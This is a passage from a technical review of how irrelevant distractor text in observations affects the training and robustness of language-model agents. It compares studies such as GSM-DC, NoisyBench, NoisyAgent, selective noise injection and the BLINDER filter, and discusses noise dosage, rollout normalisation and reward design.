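Even if distractors weaken shortcuts, that does not fully explain the Meta results. Song, Lee, Weltevrede and their colleagues all tested agents on new versions of the training task, such as new levels of the same game. It is easy to see why an agent that has stopped relying on the scoreboard would do better in a new Sonic level, but less obvious why an agent with fewer Sokoban shortcuts would be better at shopping.

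If distractors in one environment affect an agent's performance in another, the most likely reason is forgetting. All of a model's skills depend on the same parameters, so a habit learned in one environment can displace useful behaviour in others. For example, an agent that learns to act on a few familiar phrases in ALFWorld may do the same in WebShop, where it has to read whole product descriptions. If distractors made such habits earn less reward, the agent would be more likely to keep reading carefully and might retain more of its shopping skill.

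An experiment by Liu and colleagues offers some support. Starting from Ckpt V1, they trained agents in ALFWorld with and without written reasoning. The agents without reasoning succeeded in 77.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.0% for those that reasoned, but their success rate in WebShop was only 0.8%, compared with 15.2%. The researchers think the agents without reasoning had learned brittle patterns that worked only in ALFWorld.

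The other results are less consistent. Agents trained in WebShop without reasoning did better in Sokoban than those trained with reasoning, at 17.8% against 12.8% from Ckpt V1 and 12.5% against 9.0% from Ckpt V2. The agents trained without reasoning were apparently also tested without it, so some of the WebShop scores may be low simply because this model needs to reason to shop.

Yang and colleagues' method could test the link between shortcuts and forgetting more directly. A researcher could take the existing Meta agents, change only the step count in a prompt, and measure how often the chosen action changes. If agents trained with distractors were less sensitive to the count and also kept more of their other skills, that would support Liu and colleagues' explanation. If they were just as sensitive to the count but had drifted less from the starting policy, the distractors would be protecting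 old skills without reducing the agents' dependence on shortcuts.

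## How the amount and kind of distractor change the result

Liu and colleagues give a rule for how much irrelevant text to add when using state randomisation, but largely let the developer choose what the text is about.

### The rule for choosing the noise volume

Liu and colleagues say that adding too little text may not noticeably change out-of-domain performance, while adding too much makes the task too hard to learn and hurts in-domain performance. They therefore advise raising ε until the in-domain success rate drops significantly.

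The rule is practical because developers can always measure success in the training environment, even when they don't know where the agent will be used. However, it finds the largest amount of text the agent can tolerate, which is the best amount only if the out-of-domain benefit keeps growing until learning starts to suffer. The Meta team didn't publish a curve of out-of-domain performance against the amount of text, which could show whether this happens.

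Their results don't look much like what this rule would produce. In-domain success rose in four of the six pairs, so they could have added more text under the rule in those cases.

The rule also does not define a significant drop or specify whether to measure success on clean or cluttered observations. Cluttered observations are harder to read, so success on them could fall even if the agent had learned the task equally well. The Meta team also limited ALFWorld prompts to 2,048 tokens, which a large enough ε would exceed.

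A developer with three environments could do better by training in one, choosing ε based on the agent's performance in another, and keeping the third for a final test.

### A dose experiment in arithmetic

The clearest evidence on how the amount of distractor matters comes from supervised training of a language model, with no environment, actions or rewards. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on worked solutions to 30,000 synthetic arithmetic problems.

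The GSM-DC benchmark builds each problem from a graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the second quantity depends on the first. The code picks a path through the graph that leads to the answer, then adds distractor nodes off that path. A distractor can be a fixed number or depend on quantities in the solution, but nothing in the solution depends on a distractor, so the answer stays the same. The code then writes each node as a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

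In one two-step problem, an arts campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, a science park has one more Zion market than that, and the question is how many Zion markets the science park has. The light version adds one irrelevant sentence about an engineering campus. The hard version adds fourteen irrelevant sentences about similar markets in similar places, some of which define other quantities as sums that include the two from the original problem.

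The number of distractors at each level depends on the length of the problem. For two-step problems, light means 0 to 2 distractors, medium means 3 or 4, and hard means 5 or more. For problems with 11 to 15 steps, light means none, medium means 1 or 2, and hard means 3 or more.

The training problems had 2 to 15 steps. Yang and colleagues tested each model on new problems of those lengths and on longer ones with 16 to 22 steps. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions.

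| Trained with | Short problems, with distractors | Long problems, with distractors | All, with distractors | Short problems, clean | Long problems, clean | All, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9 | 13.2 | 32.4 | 82.0 | 17.1 | 60.3 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 46.6 | 67.3 | 7.1 | 46.6 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 47.4 | 69.4 | 10.0 | 50.4 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 18.6 | 59.5 | 82.3 | 19.9 | 61.2 |
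| A mix of levels | 73.2 | 15.3 | 57.9 | 78.1 | 15.6 | 57.4 |

(The overall figures differ from the weighted averages of the short and long ones by up to about four points, but the order is the same either way.)

On problems with distractors, every kind of distractor training beat clean training overall, and hard training did best. On clean problems, light and medium training did worse than clean training, while hard training did about as well. The model trained on hard problems also did best on lightly distracted ones. It solved 78.4% of the short ones, compared with 67.2% for the model trained on light problems, so its lead isn't only due to being tested on the kind of problem it was trained on.

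Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety. They also tried adding clean problems to the mix of levels, roughly as the Meta team did by leaving half the rollouts clean. Adding them gave 70.0% accuracy on short problems with distractors, slightly below the 73.2% for the mix alone.

The amount of distractor content doesn't easily explain the poor results of light training. The light training set had no distractors in problems with 11 or more steps, yet the resulting model scored 7.1% on long clean problems, against 17.1% for the model trained only on clean problems. A few extra sentences in the shorter problems seem unlikely to cause such a large drop. The training sets may have differed in some other way, or the drop may be due to chance, which can't be ruled out because the tables don't report variation between runs.

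### Whether small amounts are the safe choice

In GSM-DC, a small amount of irrelevant text gave the worst results on clean problems, although Liu and colleagues recommend small amounts.

GSM-DC also shows how the rule for ε could fail. A developer who followed it there would start with light distractors, see accuracy on short clean problems fall from 82.0% to 67.3%, and stop. They would never try the hard level, where accuracy was back at 82.3% on clean problems and highest on distracted ones. The rule works only if in-domain performance gets steadily worse as the amount of distracting content increases.

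The arithmetic result may not apply directly to agents. Supervised training gives the model a correct solution however cluttered the problem is, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to find one itself. An amount of distractor content that works well in supervised training could therefore leave an agent with no successes to learn from.

Unlike GSM-DC, whose long problems are still arithmetic about supermarkets, the Meta experiments tested whether a skill survives training in another domain. Some of their largest gains came from WebShop, where the added text was only 1–3% of the average observation length. That amount may be enough to reduce forgetting even if it is too small to teach a model to ignore distractors.

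Until someone publishes a curve showing how agents' performance changes with the amount of distractor, it makes sense to test several amounts, including a large one, and compare each with a run without distractors, rather than stopping at the first drop in performance.

### Distractors that resemble the task

More research covers which kinds of distractor matter, but most of it tests models that are already trained. Researchers add text to the model's prompt and measure how much its accuracy falls. This shows how well the model resists distractors, not what it would learn from training on them.

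In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built the NoisyBench benchmark from eleven existing tests of document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They ran each test clean and with three kinds of added text: a random document, a random chat history, and a "hard negative", which is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

The table gives January 2026 scores for a leading commercial model from 2025 and a small open model. Lee and colleagues averaged the eleven test scores with the harmonic mean, which heavily weights the lowest scores. The ordinary averages of the same scores are in brackets.

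| Added text | Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 (80.2) | 32.4 (48.5) |
| Random document | 70.8 (74.2) | 11.6 (36.2) |
| Random chat history | 62.5 (67.3) | 23.0 (37.2) |
| Hard negative | 48.0 (57.0) | 6.3 (26.8) |

Hard negatives lowered both models' scores the most. The small model's score fell by 81% on the harmonic mean and by 45% on the arithmetic mean. Most of the difference comes from a customer-service test on which it scored 10.2 even without distractors.

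Random text also lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 90.0 with a random document and to 84.0 with a random chat history. In one passage, Lee and colleagues attribute a larger drop, to 60.5, to random distractors, but their table shows that score for hard negatives.

Lee and colleagues also measured how similar each piece of added text was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning was probably not caused by having more to read. They think the models were checking whether similar-looking text was useful. But a passage written to resemble a question may also be more misleading than a random document, and grouping by similarity can't separate the two effects.

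When the researchers gave the models tools such as a document search and a calculator, the resulting agents did better than the plain models on clean tests but worse with every kind of added text. One likely reason is that an agent uses its conclusions in later steps, so an early mistake based on a distractor can lead to more mistakes.

In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) more cleanly separated the effect of a distractor's similarity from the effect of its length. They gave models logic puzzles with rules such as "every student who has passed the exam is eligible to graduate", and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. Each distractor was an extra rule that shared a term with the real rules but did not change the answer. For example, their code might copy a real rule and replace one of its terms with a new one.

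The table shows accuracy in per cent, published in June 2026.

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 62.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1 | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 |

Twenty distractors added about 600 tokens to a puzzle. To test whether the extra length lowered accuracy, Zheng and colleagues instead added 600 tokens of filler to the clean puzzles and gave them to Qwen3-32B, the model whose accuracy had dropped the most. Its accuracy fell by only one point, to 75.7%, compared with 26 points with related rules as distractors, so almost all of the damage came from what the distractors were about. However, the filler consisted of placeholders for unimportant content,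 which a model can easily skip, and varied unrelated text might have done more harm.

Liu and colleagues measure perceptual load by character count. By that measure, the filler and the twenty rules add about the same load, but the filler did almost no harm while the rules reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy by a third.

### How the dose matters at test time

The damage from distractors does not always grow in proportion to their number. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models a question, a passage containing the answer and a lot of other text. They kept the total length fixed and varied how much of the other text was on the same topic as the question. The rest was either repeated filler ("The grass is green. The sky is blue…") or random Wikipedia passages.

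One of their models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from which the Meta team built both starting policies. Given 128,000 tokens of text, it answered 87.0% of one set of factual questions correctly when all the other text was filler. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when a tenth of the other text was on topic and to 62.0% when all of it was, so the first tenth caused more than half the loss.

Gao and colleagues explain this by attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its prompt. The weights add up to 1, so the passages compete. If p is the share of the other text that is on topic, the weight on the answer passage is

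1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a is the pull the other text would have if it were all filler, b is its pull if it were all on topic, and c is the pull of the rest of the prompt. In the Llama model, b was about 340 times as large as a. At p = 0.1, the on-topic text already accounts for about 97% of the pull from distractors, and adding more makes relatively little difference.

Agents usually read much shorter prompts. The Meta team allowed at most 4,096 tokens in WebShop and Sokoban, and at about that length the first tenth did not lower accuracy on the same questions, which was 89.0% before and 89.5% after. This may be because, under the formula, the answer passage receives roughly 32 times as much weight when there is 32 times less text, which is probably enough whatever the other text is about.

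Short prompts protected less against distractors when a question required combining facts. On a set of such questions, adding the first tenth of on-topic text lowered accuracy at 4,000 tokens from 86.5% to 77.5%. Replacing the filler with random, unrelated passages also lowered accuracy, to 80.0%. An agent that has to combine what it reads over many turns may be closer to this case.

Yang and colleagues also found that distractors do more harm when a problem takes more reasoning steps. In their 2025 tests of already trained models, going from one distractor to fifteen cut accuracy on five-step problems from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and estimate that δ for Grok-3-Beta rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The formula can't hold over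 the whole range, because with δ = 0.49 an error rate of 57% at one distractor would pass 100% by the fourth, but the trend toward greater harm on longer problems is clear enough.

Irrelevant rules barely affect some newer models when the reasoning is short. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports tests from November 2026 on four-step deductions with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Several open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 27B, made no mistakes even with all 128. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the first to make errors, with 90% accuracy at 32 rules, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% at 64. Neither size nor training for reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

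The Meta experiments therefore used a model that is relatively easy to distract. A model that already ignores distracting text would make few mistakes because of it, so it might learn less from training with it.

### Visual distractors in reasoning models

Reasoning step by step could help a model ignore a distractor, or give it more chances to use one. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (June 2026) tested this with images in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* They used an image generator to add a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 pictures from mathematics and general-knowledge tests, and people checked that the correct answers had not changed.

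Models trained for long reasoning lost more points than the ordinary models they were built on. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 80.0% to 73.7%, a loss of 6.3 points, while five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. In a newer pair, the ordinary Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. Among commercial models, GPT-4o lost 7.5 points and GPT-5 lost 3.6.

With blur, noise or similar damage to the same pictures instead of distractors, the reasoning models kept about as much of their accuracy as the ordinary ones. This supports distinguishing corrupted observations from distractors, since a model can cope well with one and poorly with the other.

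GPT-5 mentioned the added detail in 9.1% of its correct answers and 53.4% of its wrong ones. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that models often treat the detail as relevant and reason from it to a wrong answer. The figures alone don't prove that the detail caused the errors, because a model that is already stuck may mention anything in the picture.

Text models can become less accurate as they reason for longer about problems that contain distractors. An earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), extended this finding to images.

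Reasoning does not generally make distractors more harmful. In the logic puzzles, twenty distractors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 13.4 points with reasoning turned off and by 1.7 points with it set to high. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar difference, with losses of 21.5 and 2.6 points. Those puzzles can be hard to solve without reasoning, and a careful solver can establish that an extra rule doesn't help reach the answer. Some of the visual details, however, were designed to suggest a plausible wrong answer.

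### From harm at test time to benefit in training

A distractor that greatly harms performance at test time is not necessarily a good one to train on. But agents trained with GRPO learn only from distractors that sometimes cause mistakes. Related rules often cause mistakes, while filler rarely does.

Which text works best should depend on what explains the Meta results. If state randomisation helps by giving agents practice at selecting what matters, text that resembles the task should help most, but if it helps by varying the observations or preserving vocabulary, unrelated text should work just as well.

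The more a distractor resembles the task, the more likely it also is to mislead, as with the invented knife in a task about finding knives. GSM-DC and the logic puzzles avoid this problem because their code can guarantee that the distractor doesn't change the answer.

*World-Gymnast* (February 2026) provides some evidence from reinforcement learning with distractors that resemble real clutter. It used an image generator to add random objects to the scenes in which a simulated robot arm practised. On new cluttered scenes, the resulting policy was more robust than one trained by reinforcement learning on the original scenes alone. It also did better on the original, uncluttered tasks, much as Chen and colleagues found with noisy tools and customers. However, the cluttered scenes were added to the original training data, so the policy may have benefited partly from having more scenes to practise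 in. The tests also covered the same kinds of task as the training, so they don't show whether clutter helps an agent keep unrelated skills.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding pages from an online shop outside the test environments, text about painted walls and other fixtures, or text about household objects that are never the goal, but they do not compare the three. A researcher could find out which is best for transfer by training a separate set of ALFWorld agents with each kind, using equal amounts of added text, and then giving every set the same out-of-domain tests, with and without distractors.

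## Keeping training stable when observations are noisy

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data by acting, so distractors that cause too many mistakes can stop it from learning at all. When a distractor causes a wrong action, the rest of the rollout continues from the resulting state and may earn no reward.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a distractor causes a fatal mistake on 2% of turns, 45% of 30-turn rollouts fail. With GRPO, the agent also learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time gets at least one success in 57% of groups of eight rollouts. If noise cuts its success rate to 2%, only 15% of groups contain a success.

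*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) studies tool failures by replacing randomly chosen tool results with an error message during training. In the tests, the tools always worked. A model with 3 billion parameters tolerated low failure rates, but when 10% of calls failed, it learned more slowly and less steadily, and it scored lower on the tests. At that rate, an agent that makes ten calls meets at least one failure in 65% of its attempts.

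### Selective noise injection

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) proposed an early remedy in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*. They added noise inside the network rather than to the observation. One source was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Another was an information bottleneck, which passes on a compressed and slightly random version of what the agent observes. Such noise often reduces overfitting in supervised learning, and they wanted to know why it worked less well in reinforcement learning.

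Their agents learned with PPO, an older method than GRPO, in which a second network called the critic estimates future reward. The update adds up terms of the form

[π(aₜ|sₜ) / πʳ(aₜ|sₜ)] × ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

where πʳ is the copy of the policy that collected the rollouts, π is the policy that training is now changing, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a discount on future reward.

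Noise in πʳ makes the agent take bad actions, which can end an episode before the agent reaches any reward. Noise in V makes the estimate of how well an action turned out less reliable.

Dropout can also distort the ratio π/πʳ, which corrects for changes in the policy since it collected the data. The ratio should be 1 if the policy hasn't changed. Suppose the network gives an action a probability of 0.5 when the agent acts. During the update, dropout switches off different parts of the network, and the same action gets 0.25. The ratio is now 0.5, although no weight has changed. Across many actions, such errors make the gradient vary widely.

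Selective noise injection switches the noise off while the agent acts and whenever the critic makes an estimate. The update is a mixture of two gradients, computed from the same rollouts:

λ G(π̄ʳ, π̄, V̄) + (1 − λ) G(π̄ʳ, π, V̄)

A bar marks a network with its noise switched off. The first gradient contains no injected noise, so its ratio is accurate. The second applies noise only to the policy being trained, so that policy still learns to work despite the noise. The variance falls because noise now enters through only one part of one term.

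Igl and colleagues tested the method in a grid game where the agent crosses up to three connected rooms, with a new layout each time. With the bottleneck and selective noise injection, the agent solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room ones. Every other agent solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. The method did slightly worse in single rooms, which they attribute to the agent acting less randomly.

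They also used CoinRun, the game in which Lee and colleagues had tested random filters. Dropout lowered scores on new levels compared with an agent trained with only a weight penalty and altered images. Selective noise injection reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. Combined with the bottleneck, it beat all the other agents, and λ = 0.5 worked better than λ = 1, so the noisy gradient helped.

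Only part of this problem carries over to state randomisation. GRPO has no critic, and the distractors don't distort the policy ratio if the code updates the model on the same altered text the agent saw during the rollout. The main remaining risk is that a distracted agent collects worse rollouts.

The closest equivalent of selective noise injection for text would be to let the agent act on clean observations and insert distractors only for the policy update. The agent would learn to choose the same action when the prompt contains distractors, and the distractors could not degrade the data it collects. But it would get no practice at recovering from mistakes that distractors cause.

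### Mixing clean and noisy rollouts

Chen and colleagues, who trained customer-service agents with unreliable tools and difficult customers, leave the noise in the rollouts but limit how many have it. Their method, NoisyAgent, starts with clean rollouts only. As training goes on, it adds noise to some of the rollouts for each task and tracks the gap

Δ = success rate of clean rollouts − success rate of noisy rollouts

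for each type of noise. When Δ falls below 0.05, the code makes that noise harder and applies it to more rollouts, up to half of the total.

For state randomisation, Liu and colleagues advised adding text until in-domain success drops. The NoisyAgent rule is better defined because it uses a numerical threshold and compares clean and noisy success at the same point in training.

However, a small gap doesn't always mean an agent handles noise well, since an agent that fails nearly every task also has a small gap. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 1.75% of travel tasks without noise and 0.75% with it. The untrained model's gap on the test benchmarks was below five points in four of the six services. If the training noise had a similar effect, the schedule would have started adding more noise before the agent had learned to handle any.

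The gap Δ is also hard to measure precisely. Chen and colleagues report training batches of 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each in the main text, but 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each in the appendix. For an agent that succeeds half the time, with half its rollouts noisy, the standard error of Δ over one batch is about 0.02 for the larger batch size and 0.04 for the smaller. The larger error is nearly as large as the threshold, so the code would need to average Δ over several batches.

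### Comparing noisy rollouts with each other

Noisy rollouts fail more often than clean ones, which creates a problem when GRPO compares the two. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the mean and standard deviation of rewards separately for the clean and noisy rollouts of each task.

Suppose that three of four clean rollouts succeed and one of four noisy rollouts does. The table shows the advantage that each rollout gets.

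| Normalisation | Clean success | Clean failure | Noisy success | Noisy failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Clean and noisy separately | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Normalising all eight rollouts together gives the clean ones advantages that add up to +2 and the noisy ones advantages that add up to −2. Part of that difference comes from which rollouts happened to get the noise, rather than from how well the agent acted. In this example, that accounts for a quarter of the variance in reward. Normalising the clean and noisy rollouts separately removes this source of variance and gives a success under noise three times the weight of a clean success.

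Pooling adds variance but little bias, because subtracting the same average from every reward leaves the expected direction of the update essentially unchanged, as long as the average doesn't depend on the action.

The two methods differ more when every noisy rollout fails. If three of the four clean rollouts still succeed, pooling gives each noisy failure an advantage of −0.77, which discourages whatever the agent did under noise without giving it a better example to follow. Separate normalisation gives all four noisy rollouts an advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing from them.

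The Meta runs from Ckpt V2 pooled rollouts with and without distractors. It is unclear whether normalising the two groups separately would have improved the runs, because Chen and colleagues did not test separate normalisation apart from the rest of their method.

Two methods for image-reading models deliberately pool clean and noisy rollouts. *NoisyRollout* (2025) combines rollouts from clean and distorted images in one group and reports better results than ordinary GRPO. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) adds random noise to the model's internal state at the start of some answers. It normalises all the answers together so that any systematic difference between the clean and noisy halves becomes part of the learning signal.

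Both of these methods also reduce the noise as training proceeds, whereas NoisyAgent increases it. This is probably because the two methods use noise mainly to produce more varied answers, and the trained model will be used on clean images. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, want agents that still work when a tool fails.

State randomisation partly resembles each, since the Meta team trained with distractors and tested without them. They kept ε fixed throughout training. Runs with a rising or falling ε would show whether either schedule works better for this purpose.

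### Which parts of the method helped

Chen and colleagues removed parts of NoisyAgent one at a time and tested the resulting 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agents on food-delivery tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training | Tested with noise | Tested without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
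| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

The agent trained with noise in every rollout learned almost nothing, even on the clean test. This is consistent with noise harming training mainly by spoiling the agent's data. But the code needs clean rollouts to calculate Δ, so this run must also have lacked the schedule as described, and probably the clean start too. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

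The evidence that the schedule helps is weak. The scores are all multiples of 0.25, which fits 100 tasks with four attempts each, so the schedule's 1.5-point benefit under noise would be a difference of six successful attempts out of 400.

The advantage on clean tests is also small for delivery (one point). But NoisyAgent beat clean training with the same algorithm in all twelve clean-test comparisons across the six services, by an average of 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. Such consistent gains make a real benefit likely.

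The Meta runs from Ckpt V1 apparently also had noise in every rollout, yet those agents learned their training tasks slightly better than agents trained on clean text. The difference is probably due to the kind of noise, since a failed tool can prevent the agent from getting information it needs, while an invented advertisement only adds irrelevant text.

Chen and colleagues also found that on retail tasks with noise, the NoisyAgent model made 11.4 tool calls per attempt, compared with 13.7 after clean training, and wrote about twice as much output. In one task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model found both orders but then started recommending desk lamps, while the trained one processed the returns.

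Under noise, the trained model solved 23 retail tasks that the untrained model did not. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered the right information but failed to act on it. A comparison with the cleanly trained agent would be more useful, because any reinforcement learning might have fixed this fault.

The appendix lists training tasks from the same six services that the tests cover, so these results show resistance to noise, not transfer to unseen domains.

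### How much harm comes from irrelevant content

In NoisyAgent, only the "redundant" types of noise (long-winded customers and needlessly detailed tool results) are irrelevant content. Chen and colleagues do not report separate results for each type of noise, so readers cannot tell whether training on redundant content helped.

The NoisyAgent team used *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds noise to established tests of customer service and search. The benchmark has results by type of noise for existing models, but not for the effects of training. The two teams overlap and use similar categories of noise, so NoisyAgent had an advantage over methods that trained on clean tasks.

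Wang and colleagues identified common problems in logs of real conversations with agents. They wrote a prompt instructing a language model to imitate these problems, and revised it to lower a strong agent's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. They used the same final prompt to generate noise for every model they tested.

Across 24 models, noise reduced accuracy by an average of 20.8%. On one customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on fell from 81% to 61% with noise in the tools, and to 72% with noise in the customers' messages. Most models lost more accuracy when noise arrived in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because an agent acts more confidently on what it has read by then.

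In one example, an airline passenger asks how many suitcases a booking allows. The clean tool output is a short record with the airports, the cabin and the number of bags. The redundant version adds a time zone, a log number and a debugging code. It also omits the number of bags that cost extra, so even this example does more than add irrelevant content.

The table shows the average loss in percentage points across the 16 models for which the appendix gives results by type.

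| Service | Failed tool calls | Redundant tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 27.4 | 1.6 |
| Retail | 40.2 | 7.1 |

On these tasks, redundant output did far less harm than failures. The figures for the other two services look unreliable. For in-store services, all 16 models score the same with redundant output as with clean output. For airlines, redundant output lowered scores by 15.2 points, about as much as failures did, but 15 of the 16 scores are identical to those for redundant customer messages. Copying errors seem the most likely explanation, which is a reason for some caution about the delivery and retail figures too.

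If the delivery and retail results are roughly right, training on irrelevant content requires less protection against instability than training with broken tools. A developer using state randomisation may not need a schedule or a fixed share of clean rollouts unless the distractors closely resemble the task.

### Whether rewarding success is enough

All these methods reward the agent only for the final result. The reward is therefore the same whether the agent ignored a distractor or followed it and then recovered. Failures caused by a distractor also get the same reward as failures caused by a lack of knowledge.

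Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, tested whether a more specific reward would help. They made a training set, NoisyInstruct, from questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. Each question comes with a distractor, a hint, both or neither. A hint is a passage that helps with the question without giving the answer.

They trained three models in several ways, including supervised training on the answers and useful passages, and GRPO with a reward for a correct answer in the right format. A third method added a rationale-aware reward (RARE). The model earns this extra reward if it copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning and a second model judges that this text matches the right passage.

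The table gives harmonic-mean scores on NoisyBench.

| Model | Distractor in the test | Untrained | Supervised | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random document | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| | Random chat | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| | Hard negative | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random document | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
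| | Random chat | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| | Hard negative | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random document | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| | Random chat | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| | Hard negative | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The 44.6 is a correction of the 55.5 that Lee and colleagues report. Their figure would be an improvement of 55.4% over the untrained model, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is about 44.6, an improvement of 25%. Even this smaller improvement depends heavily on one logic test, where RARE scored 33.4 and the outcome reward alone scored 15.9. With a score of 15.9 on that test, RARE would have averaged 39.4.

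Supervised training lowered the score in eight of the nine rows. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, which would also explain why supervised training on distractors worked well in the arithmetic experiment. The arithmetic models were tested on problems much like those they trained on, while NoisyBench covers many kinds of task that the training could have made the models worse at.

The outcome reward helped in eight of the nine rows, and adding RARE gave the best score in all nine. On hard negatives, the most difficult distractors, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with the outcome reward and to 33.4 with RARE added. The largest model gained much less from either. RARE also improved scores on clean tests, and the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell during training.

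The experiment has no run with the same questions and rewards but without distractors, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the distractors and how much from further reinforcement learning.

RARE may also have helped partly because Lee and colleagues generated only three answers per question. At a success rate of 20%, all three answers get the same outcome reward 52% of the time, which gives GRPO no learning signal. A second reward makes these ties less common. With eight answers per question, ties would occur only 17% of the time at the same success rate, so a developer who generates more answers might gain less from RARE.

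*LongRLVR* (2026) gives a more general argument for rewarding the choice of source. It splits the task into selecting the relevant parts of a long text and answering from them, and proves that the gradient for the selection step vanishes when only the outcome is rewarded.

For example, if an answer requires three passages and the model picks each with a probability of 10%, it picks all three only once in a thousand attempts. In the other attempts, picking a correct passage usually earns nothing. If each correct pick earned a reward, about 27% of attempts would receive at least one. *LongRLVR* uses this kind of reward, with a score that also falls when the model picks passages it doesn't need.

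State randomisation leaves the reward unchanged by definition, so combining it with RARE would create a different technique. The combination would be fairly easy to build, because the training code already tracks which sentences it inserted. The code could give a small bonus when the agent's written reasoning relied only on the original observation.

An agent might earn this bonus just by learning to recognise the templates, such as "You notice a … that looks …". Original observations also contain irrelevant details, but the bonus would teach the agent to ignore only the added ones. For example, an agent looking for a mug would learn to ignore an invented towel but not a real butter knife on the countertop.

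## The opposite approach: removing irrelevant content

State randomisation adds irrelevant content to an agent's observations, while most other work on irrelevant content aims to remove it, either by deleting it before the agent reads it or by training part of the agent to filter it out.

Removing distractors helps an agent with its current task, whereas the Meta researchers added them to protect its skills in other environments. The two approaches conflict when a developer has to decide what the agent should read during training.

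### Choosing what to tell the agent

In *Selective Perception*, Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues (2023) built a filter called BLINDER for language-model agents and tested it in NetHack, a dungeon game whose text description lists 30 to 40 facts at a time. An agent that has to eat an apple, for example, needs to know where the apple is, but not that it is carrying a sling.

BLINDER builds a shorter description one fact at a time. Let τ be the task, X the facts chosen so far, and V(X, τ) an estimate of how useful those facts are.

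1. Start with no facts in X.
2. For each unused fact ω, calculate V(X ∪ {ω}, τ).
3. Add the fact with the highest value, provided that it beats V(X, τ).
4. Repeat until no fact raises the value, then show X to the agent.

Choosing four facts out of 40 this way takes 190 evaluations of V, including the last round, in which no fact qualifies.

To train V, the researchers collected 25 expert attempts at NetHack tasks, containing 148 correct actions. They showed the agent's model random selections of facts and measured the probability it assigned to the correct action a*. This probability, p(a* | X, τ), is the reward that V, a language model with 780 million parameters, learns to predict. Training V doesn't change the agent's own model, so that model loses nothing it had already learned.

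In the final version of *Selective Perception* (Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues, 2024), the BLINDER filter shortened the agent's input by 87% in NetHack and 99% in a task where a robot arm arranges objects. Success rates rose by a relative 158% and 54%, respectively. The filter also worked for GPT-3.5, a larger model that was not used to train it.

BLINDER still kept some useless facts, such as the sling and the time in its description for the apple task. The reward doesn't penalize length, so training does little to remove facts that the agent would ignore anyway.

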